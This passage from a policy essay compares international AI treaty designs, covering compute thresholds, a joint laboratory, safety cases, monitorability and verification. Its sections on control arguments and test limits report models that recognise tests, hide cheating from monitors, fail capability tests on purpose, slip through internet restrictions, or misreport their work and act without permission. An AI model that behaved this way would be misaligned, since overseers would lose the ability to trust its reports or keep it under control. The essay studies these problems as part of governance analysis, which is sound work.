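| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Banned | Joint laboratory only, barely | Below |
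| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | Banned | Banned for everyone | Below |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Banned | Banned for everyone | Half-way to the cap |

Under MAGIC, the four models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would belong to the joint laboratory. The scheme proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues sets no numerical thresholds, so a committee would have to decide whether GPT-4 posed a tolerable risk.

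This makes tiered licensing look less like a compromise. GPT-3 is the most capable model in the table that a company could have licensed under Miotti's treaty. Both 2023 treaties would in effect ban frontier development and license only models several years behind. Only Aguirre's design, among those in the table, would realistically have let the developer of a recent frontier model apply for a permit, and perhaps not for much longer. If the largest training runs kept growing several-fold a year after Grok 4, some developer may have passed $10^{27}$ FLOP in 2026, but it is hard to be sure because few companies now publish the figure.

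The $10^{24}$ threshold was already out of date when Miotti proposed it. *Taking control* describes it as about the size of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 had come out seven months earlier with about twenty times as much compute. Because the treaty bans possession and use, with no exception for existing models, a government that signed it would have had to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4. MIRI's draft has the same threshold but avoids this problem by letting people keep the models they have.

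A fixed compute threshold also becomes too high as training grows more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI assumes, a model as capable as GPT-4 could be trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP after $\log_3 20 \approx 2.7$ years. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, governments would have to lower it by two-thirds every year. Under the treaty, they would meet at least once a year to review it, which might be often enough if they could agree. But Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

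Officials would also need a common way of counting compute. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and the compute used to run it. Developers now get much of a model's ability from those later stages, so counting only initial training could put the same model in a lower tier.

A threshold set too low delays harmless work, and one set too high lets somebody build AGI outside the controlled laboratory. *Taking control* mistakenly swaps these two effects. The proposals differ on how bad each error is mostly because they differ on how near the danger is.

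### Does it matter who builds it?

The argument for a joint laboratory is based on the race between developers. A company worried about its rivals will cut its safety work to release sooner, and a government worried about another government may let it. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safer designs are likely to be slower to build and less capable for the same compute, a disadvantage that some researchers call a "safety tax". Unsafe designs therefore win in a competitive market. As long as the cap holds, a single project above it has no competitor and can wait a year for a test result.

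Critics of the exemption reply that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build these systems safely, and an international laboratory would not know either. A model that can escape its developers' control can do so whoever employs them. This makes it hard to decide where to set the cap, because countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects if doing so is harmless, and if exceeding it might be fatal, that risk applies to the joint laboratory too. Critics also think governments would find it easier to defend a cap with no exceptions than a cap with one.

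Suppose $n$ projects are each trying to build a dangerous kind of system, and each independently has a probability $q$ of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - (1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.1$, that is 41% for five projects and 10% for a single joint project, before counting any benefit from working without a race. With $q = 0.9$, catastrophe is almost certain with five projects and still 90% likely with one. Assuming independence makes merging look more effective. If all five projects would fail because of the same gap in knowledge, merging them reduces the risk only by removing the race.

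So the two sides disagree mainly about $q$. Someone who thinks a careful team would probably succeed should want the joint laboratory, while someone who thinks present methods would probably fail in any hands should want a ban, because changing who builds the system would then barely help. Llerena (2024) argues that the pursuit of AGI poses existential risks and that countries need to cooperate to reduce them. This supports a treaty but leaves open whether the treaty should include a laboratory.

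MAGIC's defenders have a better answer in its stopping rule, under which the laboratory moves to a stronger model only after proving the last one safe. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and one team advancing in small steps is surely safer than five racing. But small steps help only if problems appear early, and a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with misbehaving would pass every check before that point.

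The rule also has to bind the laboratory's own staff. Their jobs and budget exist to build advanced AI, so they will be tempted, as companies are, to judge their latest model safe enough. In the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC itself makes that judgment. *Taking control* improves on this by requiring that world leaders also find the evidence compelling, although most of that evidence would come from MAGIC. Bilge's ceiling of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is cruder and probably more reliable. It would limit his laboratory to models trained with less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which the public has used since 2024 without any loss of control.

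A joint laboratory might also ease the problem of checking a rival's model. If American and Chinese scientists trained the model together, neither government would have to hand its own model's weights to the other, and each could hear about the safety tests from its own scientists. This benefit depends on whose scientists are admitted. Hausenloy and colleagues expect security to require broad membership of the moratorium but narrow access to the research, with a site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Most members would then rely on the laboratory's reports, as they now rely on those of companies.

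Some joint laboratories would do little about the AI race. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for a compute threshold and a shared "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European physics laboratory. The laboratory would pool safety research, but the letter does not clearly make it the only builder of large models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build advanced AI jointly to keep their sovereignty and gain influence. Without a cap on everyone else, their project would add another competitor to the race.

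Another way to allow some work above the line is to exempt activities instead of an institution, as MIRI's draft does. Article IV of the draft treaty accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an international council approve such exemptions by a two-thirds vote. Nobody would hold a standing right to build the most powerful general models, so the council would not have to restrain a laboratory whose purpose was to build them. It would still have to decide whether each activity was safe.

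Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether their plan is politically feasible. Miotti was more hopeful and envisioned most of the major AI powers signing his treaty within a year of the 2023 summit. None appears to have signed it.

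## What would a developer have to show?

All of these licences depend on developers being able to make a convincing safety case for their models. Engineers in other industries have long written safety cases. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator sets out what could go wrong, how likely each accident is and what would prevent it, and the regulator looks for mistakes.

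A safety case covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A good case for running a model in a sealed laboratory would therefore do little to justify selling it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, also applies safety cases to development, including whether to train a model at all. Under a treaty, a developer would probably need separate cases for training a model, letting its staff use it and releasing it.

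Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that writes software, and claims that the chance of it causing a catastrophe in the first year is below one in 100,000. The company would list the ways in which the agent could cause one, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a power grid or copying itself onto outside servers. If $r_i$ is the chance of a catastrophe by route $i$, the company has to show that $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k < 10^{-5}$. With ten routes, the average chance per route must be below one in a million. The sum omits any route that nobody thought of, so a regulator may help most by adding routes that the company missed.

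*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. If the model is too advanced for people to judge, the developer can rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have already earned trust, which the paper calls deference. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved, and they have begun to do so.

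### The model is unable to do it

To make an inability argument, testers choose tasks that are easier than the harm itself. If a model with good tools and careful prompting cannot break into a simple practice network, it almost certainly cannot black out a city. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, have published a sketch of such an argument for cyberattacks. The argument's weak point is prompting, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's score considerably. A low score may only show that the testers did not find the right prompt.

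This is still the obvious argument for weak models such as GPT-3, whose motives don't need investigating. It is becoming harder to make for frontier models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position needs a different argument, at least for cyberattacks.

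Inability would be the easiest claim for foreign inspectors to check, since most of the tests consist of sending the model questions and reading its answers. Inspectors would still have to know that they were testing the real model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer would load the weights, the inspectors would load the questions, and neither side would see the other's material. Inspectors could also compare the tested weights with the ones the company later deployed.

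Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. Their method also has trouble with a model that fails tests on purpose, whether or not its developer trained it to. The best check is to train the model further and see whether the missing ability appears, which requires much deeper access than asking it questions.

### Absence of danger and evidence of safety

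An inability argument relies on the absence of bad results, so it is only as strong as the set of tests behind it. Under Miotti's proposed affirmative standard, an untested ability counts against the model until the developer provides the missing evidence. Scholefield and colleagues review a 2024 proposal by Akash Wasil and others, who would look for this evidence in a model's outputs, its internal workings and the way its developer trained it, though they concede that the research is at an early stage.

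Anthropic made a similar commitment for models able to automate much of its research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the commitment, which requires "an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models "pursuing misaligned goals" and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. The report relied partly on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and partly on the model's limited opportunities to act on any. Most real safety cases will probably combine trust and control in this way.

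### The barriers would hold

In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and estimates how much damage it could do. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know the model's goals. Red teams play the model's part by trying to escape the sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or commit sabotage without the monitors detecting it, and the developer counts how often they succeed.

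OpenAI mainly uses this argument during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company admits that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. It also monitors the models' activity, which it estimated in August would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

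According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. Agents work quickly, and one could have an hour to do harm after the concern is first detected.

The record so far is not reassuring. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi. Asking a chatbot a question is harmless, but the restrictions were supposed to prevent it.

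Inspectors could check much of a control argument without access to the weights, since cables, firewalls and activity logs are not part of the model. They could also bring a model from their own country to play the attacker. But OpenAI, for example, would probably not want a Chinese model looking for security holes in its data centre, and any hole it found would also be useful to a thief.

Models get harder to control as they get more freedom. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training, but relies more on alignment and other safeguards once staff and customers use the model for real work, because a customer's computer isn't sealed off in the same way. The permit to deploy, which is worth the most money, therefore depends more on showing that the model is aligned, which is the hardest argument for developers to make.

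### The model can be trusted

That argument is that the model would behave well even when it had the chance not to. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has begun to test this argument from inside a developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors, and Apollo is to place a team of six inside the company for four months.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. They concern subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The last two columns below consider what a rival state's inspectors would need in order to check the same claims, and what they might learn along the way.

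| Claim | What inspectors would need | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive for subversion | Training data, grading methods and records of the developer's interventions | How to train a similar model |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | Unreleased models to experiment on, though not a copy of the weights | What the model can do |
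| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of employees' work | The company's research plans |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The model's unedited reasoning, and the monitors | How to evade the monitors |

None of these checks strictly requires handing over the weights, but a rival might value the method for building a model as much as the model itself. The claims also depend on each other, since a clean record in internal use is weak evidence if the model could hide what it was doing.

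Developers are also starting to defer to AI systems, perhaps sooner than Clymer and colleagues would have liked. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and automated investigators already examine suspicious activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest an international version, in which an AI system that both governments trust would evaluate a model without revealing anything sensitive about it. The governments would need a safety case for that system before they could trust it.

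### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The hold was a small safety condition, though OpenAI set the standard itself and judged whether it had been met. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August.

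A month later, OpenAI proposed something similar as a general practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for "structured safety documentation" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

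The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI's initial guidelines. Under these, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. They should also use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before an agent does harm. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of this awareness that blocks further progress. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

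By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. These safety cases are internal documents, written for the company's own reviewers. A treaty would need a standard that outsiders could apply, and none seems to exist. In October, the AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute hopes that best practice among developers could later inform formal standards. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a safety case, but they studied compute limits instead because the understanding of AI safety was so undeveloped.

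### Why a passed test proves little

If a model goes through $n$ independent tests without misbehaving, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about $3/n$ of such cases, because $(1 - 3/n)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily. Few of those would be catastrophes, but a developer who claims in a safety case that the model will cause less than one catastrophe in 100,000 years of use cannot support that claim by counting clean tests.

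The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and often they do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026, the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks, then suspended access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. It used the failures to build new tests before restoring limited access. Software engineers also build tests from failures, but AI developers have an additional concern that ordinary software does not usually raise, which is that the model may notice the tests.

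In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before it acted. Across 26 evaluations that differed from its training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased that suspicion and more common when they reduced it. Apollo and OpenAI therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this more directly in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model the same month by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests, and in some cases misbehaviour rose. Inspectors cannot do this through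 a chat window, because it requires reading and altering the model's internals.

Suppose again that a model has a 90% chance of being safe, and that safe models pass a test 99% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe to $0.891/(0.891 + 0.010)$, or about 99%. If unsafe models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, the test costs the same, but a pass raises the chance only to $0.891/(0.891 + 0.095)$, or about 90.4%.

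A regulator can learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model that misbehaves when it might expect to be watched is unlikely to behave better when it isn't. A failed test is therefore a better reason to refuse a permit than a passed test is to grant one, and a treaty that relied on tests would probably refuse too few permits.

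### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's reasoning, a monitor can catch a plan to cheat. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can detect such plans from the chain of thought.

The evidence from 2025 was already mixed. Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. OpenAI found that a model penalised for thinking about cheating may keep cheating but stop writing about it. That is presumably why the September guidelines keep a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model.

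In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, though it gives no measurements. It proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each agreed capability threshold, and that monitorability be the main test at the first one. Under that test, a developer would have to show that people could tell if its model was misaligned, but would not have to prove that it was aligned.

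Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar proposal eight days earlier. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would promise not to cross the limits until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. Reuters pointed out, in a report relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A treaty could not use the milestone as a safety condition until someone had settled all three.

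Monitorability has an advantage over alignment, because inspectors could test it without the model's weights. The developer could plant examples of misbehaviour, and inspectors could count how many the monitors caught. Inspectors would need to see the model's unedited reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, partly because competitors could train on it. The test would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people think to plant.

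### When proofs might serve

A mathematical proof would avoid much of this trouble because it can cover situations that nobody has tested. In formal verification, engineers state precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program always does it. The best-known success is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with about 9,000 lines of code. Its proof took around 20 person-years.

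A frontier model is far larger, but the more serious problem is that nobody can write down precisely what it would mean for a general-purpose assistant to cause no harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed proving things about the effects of an AI system's behaviour. Engineers would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. This might work for an AI that runs a power grid, but for a general assistant, engineers would have to model everything it might affect, including its users.

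Proofs would suit a treaty between rivals unusually well because they are hard to find but easy to check. A Chinese inspector could check an American proof with Chinese software. The two sides could still argue about whether the proof's model of the world was accurate, and they would have to confirm that the company was running the system described in the proof.

Estimates of when proofs of safety might be available are loose. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to rely on tests in the short term and to use mathematical models and proofs only in the longer term. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the verification methods they studied, many of them much simpler than proofs of safety, to need years of research. Proofs for AI systems with a narrow job could well arrive within several years. For general-purpose models, any date is a guess, because proofs would require a precise definition of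 harm as well as better proof software.

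## Why might a safety condition work out as a capability cap?

Without such proofs, a government that has to approve a rival's model must rely on evidence it may not believe. One argument against safety conditions is that this leaves the government with two choices. It can accept the developer's claim without any outside check, or it can keep refusing. If it keeps refusing, the treaty is in practice a capability cap, whatever developers do about safety and even if the text promises a permit.

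Refusal to permit development could become permanent in three ways. The tests might not separate safe models from unsafe ones. The parties might accept only evidence that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Or they might be unable to measure even a model's capabilities in another country, and count chips and computing operations instead.

### Tests that change nobody's mind

Suppose American officials are 70% confident that a Chinese laboratory's new model is safe, and the treaty requires 99%. Inspectors run a test that 95% of safe models pass, but 90% of unsafe models also pass because most of them detect the test and behave well. If the model passes, the officials' confidence rises only to $(0.7 \times 0.95)/(0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.90) = 0.665/0.935$, or about 71%, which is still far below the treaty's requirement.

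Odds make it easier to see how good the test would have to be. Confidence of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of unsafe ones. Going from 70% to 99% requires a ratio of $99/2.33$, or about 42, but the ratio here is 1.06. If safe models pass 95% of the time, unsafe ones must pass no more than about 2.2% of the time. Officials who started at 30% confidence, as a real rival's might, would need a ratio of 231.

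Inspectors could try to make up for a weak test by repeating it. Safe models fail 5% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, so if every run were independent, about 225 runs of a typical safe model would raise the officials' confidence that it is safe from 70% to 99%. But if the same nine in ten unsafe models recognise the test every time and behave exactly as safe ones do, repetition can only identify the other tenth, and the officials' confidence never gets beyond about 72%. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this for models that can tell testing from use, but adds that tests remain informative and that access to a model's internals might help.

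Even if the test were perfect, officials would still distrust the results. Suppose they are 70% confident that a model is safe before it is tested. No unsafe model can pass honestly, but they think a laboratory with an unsafe model would have a 10% chance of passing by cheating, perhaps by handing over a different model. A pass then raises their confidence to $0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1)$, or about 96%, and no improvement in the test can raise it further. To reach 99%, they would have to put the chance of successful cheating below about 2.4%. Scher and Thiergart think that even guaranteeing that the tested model is the one in use could take several years if existing AI chips turn out to have security flaws that nobody can repair.

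The right standard depends on the stakes. Approving a model is better than refusing it when confidence that it is safe exceeds $H/(H+B)$, with harm $H$ and benefit $B$ as before. A 99% standard therefore suits a model that would do 99 times as much harm if unsafe as good if safe. If the harm is only 20 times the benefit, officials need about 95% confidence and a test with a ratio of about 9. If it is 1,000 times the benefit, they need 99.9% confidence and a ratio of about 430, and the weak test falls short in all three cases.

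Some researchers argue that better tests alone would not solve the problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) offers a proof that no universal procedure can certify a highly capable system's safety infallibly, completely and within practical computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites related results on how hard it is to verify even simple properties of neural networks, but accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. These results are a strong objection to a treaty that requires certainty about every possible model, but a much weaker objection to one that requires 99% confidence in a particular model, because a judge who tolerates some error doesn't need an infallible procedure.

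### When the only accepted evidence is weakness

Parties that can't agree on whether a model is aligned will probably look for evidence they can agree on, and the easiest kind to check is evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. If the treaty accepts nothing else, the safety condition is a capability cap. Two laboratories whose models had the same dangerous abilities would both be refused a permit, even if one had spent years on alignment and the other had done no alignment work. A laboratory could get a permit only by making its model worse at the tested tasks, for example by leaving virology papers out of the training data.

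Such a cap covers only the abilities on the list, so a model that does nothing but predict the shapes of proteins could become as good as its developers can make it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, warns in a 2026 essay against treating AI capability as a single scale. He thinks governments could steer developers towards narrower or less autonomous systems, which might provide many of the same benefits. But he expects harsher trade-offs than Aguirre, the main advocate of that approach, hopes for. A software agent that is good at finding security holes to fix them, for example, is also good at finding them to break in. For general-purpose models, a cap on dangerous abilities is likely to hold back many useful ones.

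Few drafters would openly write a capability cap into a treaty. The Conditional Treaty's announcement, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, refers to unacceptable risks, which lets an institute consider safeguards as well as abilities. But if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about whether a safeguard worked, the list of abilities might be the only criterion both accepted.

### When nobody can measure weakness either

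A developer wants its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is much easier to arrange than the good result it wants on an alignment test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it may be impossible to prove that inspectors have drawn out enough of a sufficiently advanced model's ability.

Governments could also judge a rival's models from outside by watching what its economy and armed forces do with them. Scher and Thiergart think this would reveal some capable systems, but that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. These are among the uses that governments would most want to know about.

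Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, says that countries will want to check on each other and not take anyone "at their word". Negotiators are therefore likely to choose something that inspectors can count, such as chips or computing operations. But a rule based on the number of operations applies regardless of a model's alignment or abilities, so the safety condition becomes a compute limit.

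### How a fixed compute limit loosens

Capability can grow under a fixed compute limit as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, as MIRI assumes, the same number of operations accomplishes $3^5 = 243$ times as much after five years. The table applies this rate to the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft.

| Years after signing | What $10^{24}$ FLOP is worth in the first year's terms | Limit that would hold capability still |
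|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 3 | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 5 | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ |

After three years, a developer could legally match the training behind GPT-4, and after five it could get about halfway to Grok 4. Nobody would have shown that these models were safe. If governments kept lowering the limit to prevent this, by the fifth year the limit would be below the level at which MIRI's draft now requires developers to report a training run.

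The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. Over five years, that would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 180, or anywhere from 20 to 4,000 across the range. Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers need compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar jump after a treaty took effect could shorten the limit's useful life by two years with little warning.

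Lowering the limit also means that inspectors have to find smaller facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". It divides enforcement into keeping declared facilities within the rules, keeping new chips out of undeclared ones, and finding hidden facilities. Finding hidden facilities becomes impractical first, while the other two tasks stay manageable at low thresholds because inspectors can monitor chips individually and only a few factories make them.

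A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Sales records help track chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips might remain unaccounted for. If a government is actively hiding a site, they don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

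These numbers could make a strict treaty hard to verify. At $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip, the 100 chips in a container would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 116 days. Suppose instead that training a dangerous model takes a site with 100,000 chips today. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, 10,000 would be enough after about two years and 1,000 after about four, and a satellite would probably miss a site with only 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

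Of the eight proposals compared, four set a strict limit on training compute, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a little over six years of progress would equal that thousandfold gap. Negotiators might do better to spend a year designing a procedure for lowering the limit than arguing over its initial value.

MIRI proposes restricting algorithmic research as well as compute. Carlsmith thinks a government could do this fairly well within its own borders, but doubts it could verify that a rival was doing the same. To be confident that no secret research was under way anywhere, governments would need a surveillance system that he finds frightening in itself. Without one, each government may expect the other to keep improving its algorithms in secret, and do the same. He still thinks a large coalition could make restraint based on controlling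 compute work for at least a few years, but doubts it would last for decades.

### What an exit is still worth

The collapse argument may be too pessimistic about each of its steps. A cap with an exit gives developers a reason to work on safety that a plain cap does not. Suppose a permit is worth \$10 billion to a laboratory and a serious safety programme costs \$500 million. The programme pays for itself if it raises the chance of a permit by more than five percentage points. When officials' confidence is stuck at 71%, better alignment alone won't raise that chance, but a better test might. The laboratory with the safest model would gain most from such a test. The exit therefore encourages research on evidence that rivals would believe, but it also encourages laboratories to promote tests that make their own models look safer than they are.

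Limits that apply only to dangerous models may also be easier to defend. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post defending companies' responsible scaling policies, argues that people take such limits more seriously because they start only when a model has abilities relevant to a particular harm. It also suggests that once most companies accept a standard, governments are good at imposing it on the rest. That works within a country, but no government has authority over the United States and China.

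Inspectors can check some safety measures even if they can't check alignment. Scher and Thiergart distinguish between whether a developer is following its safety case and whether the case is any good. To check that a developer is following its case, inspectors could rerun parts of the training to see whether they match the declared plan, and look for tampering in the records of experiments. They could also confirm that the promised filters are running on the model's outputs, provided that every copy of the weights stays in a few known places. Developers would have reasons not to follow the case, since safeguards cost money and the most profitable uses may be ones that it doesn't cover.

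Scher and Thiergart think this would probably work with the right technology. Until that exists, inspectors would have to read the developer's code. So a condition about theft or misuse could work roughly as its drafters intend, and a laboratory that improved its filters could earn a permit. But a safety condition would still act as a capability cap for models whose own aims are in doubt, and those will probably make up a growing share of frontier models.

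Governments could also raise the limits in small steps. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one that has run for a year without serious trouble, officials might start at 95% confidence instead of 70%, and would need a test with a ratio of about 5 to reach 99%. If the step could do at most 20 times as much harm as good, the required confidence falls to about 95.2%, and the weak test from the first example would just be enough.

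Like the small steps planned for MAGIC, this approach works only if problems appear early. The risks also add up. If ten steps are each approved at 99% confidence, there is an almost 10% chance that at least one of the models is unsafe. The steps also have to be small in practice. If governments raise a compute limit tenfold after two years, algorithmic progress over that time makes it a ninetyfold increase in effective training compute.

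Finally, verification may improve. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check what it was doing. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But stronger AI would also help governments cheat. An elite hacking operation today might employ the equivalent of a thousand people, while a government with capable AI might one day deploy 100,000 expert systems against security hardware that takes years to replace. If compute-based restraint holds for only a few years and verification takes years to develop, governments need to start the research before they sign a treaty.

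### Restraint that can approve the next step

Carlsmith's essay makes the most developed case for letting AI development continue once safety is shown. He wants governments to be able to stop development if they need to, which he calls "building the brakes". But he prefers something closer to a responsible scaling policy than to a single pause that ends when somebody solves alignment. There would be safety standards at every new level of capability and a realistic way to meet them. Governments could also relax the standards if a project outside the agreement was catching up, since a strict rule does little good if a more careless developer reaches the same capabilities first.

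He also questions how much distrust there has to be. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but it adds 40 points of risk if the rival is going slowly. Counting extinction alone, and assuming the country that races gets there first, going slowly is the better choice if you think the rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. A government that sees it this way has much less reason to cheat, so its rival could accept weaker evidence. But a government that doesn't believe in the risk would race anyway, and one that badly wants to win might too.

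Carlsmith expects approval to be the most difficult part. Within one country, companies can submit safety cases to a regulator that builds no AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without making any. Between rival governments, some of the regulator's staff would come from the other side, or might secretly work for it. Each government would expect its best algorithms to leak, and a leak would help any hidden project training on unmonitored chips. Showing that a model is safe could therefore shorten how long the limit works.

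Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Governments could share their methods openly, but the leading country would give up its lead. They could stop development with no provision for approvals, but he thinks that would be a serious policy failure and would make countries less likely to sign. He hopes for something in between, such as AI-assisted checks or evaluators whom both sides accept as neutral.

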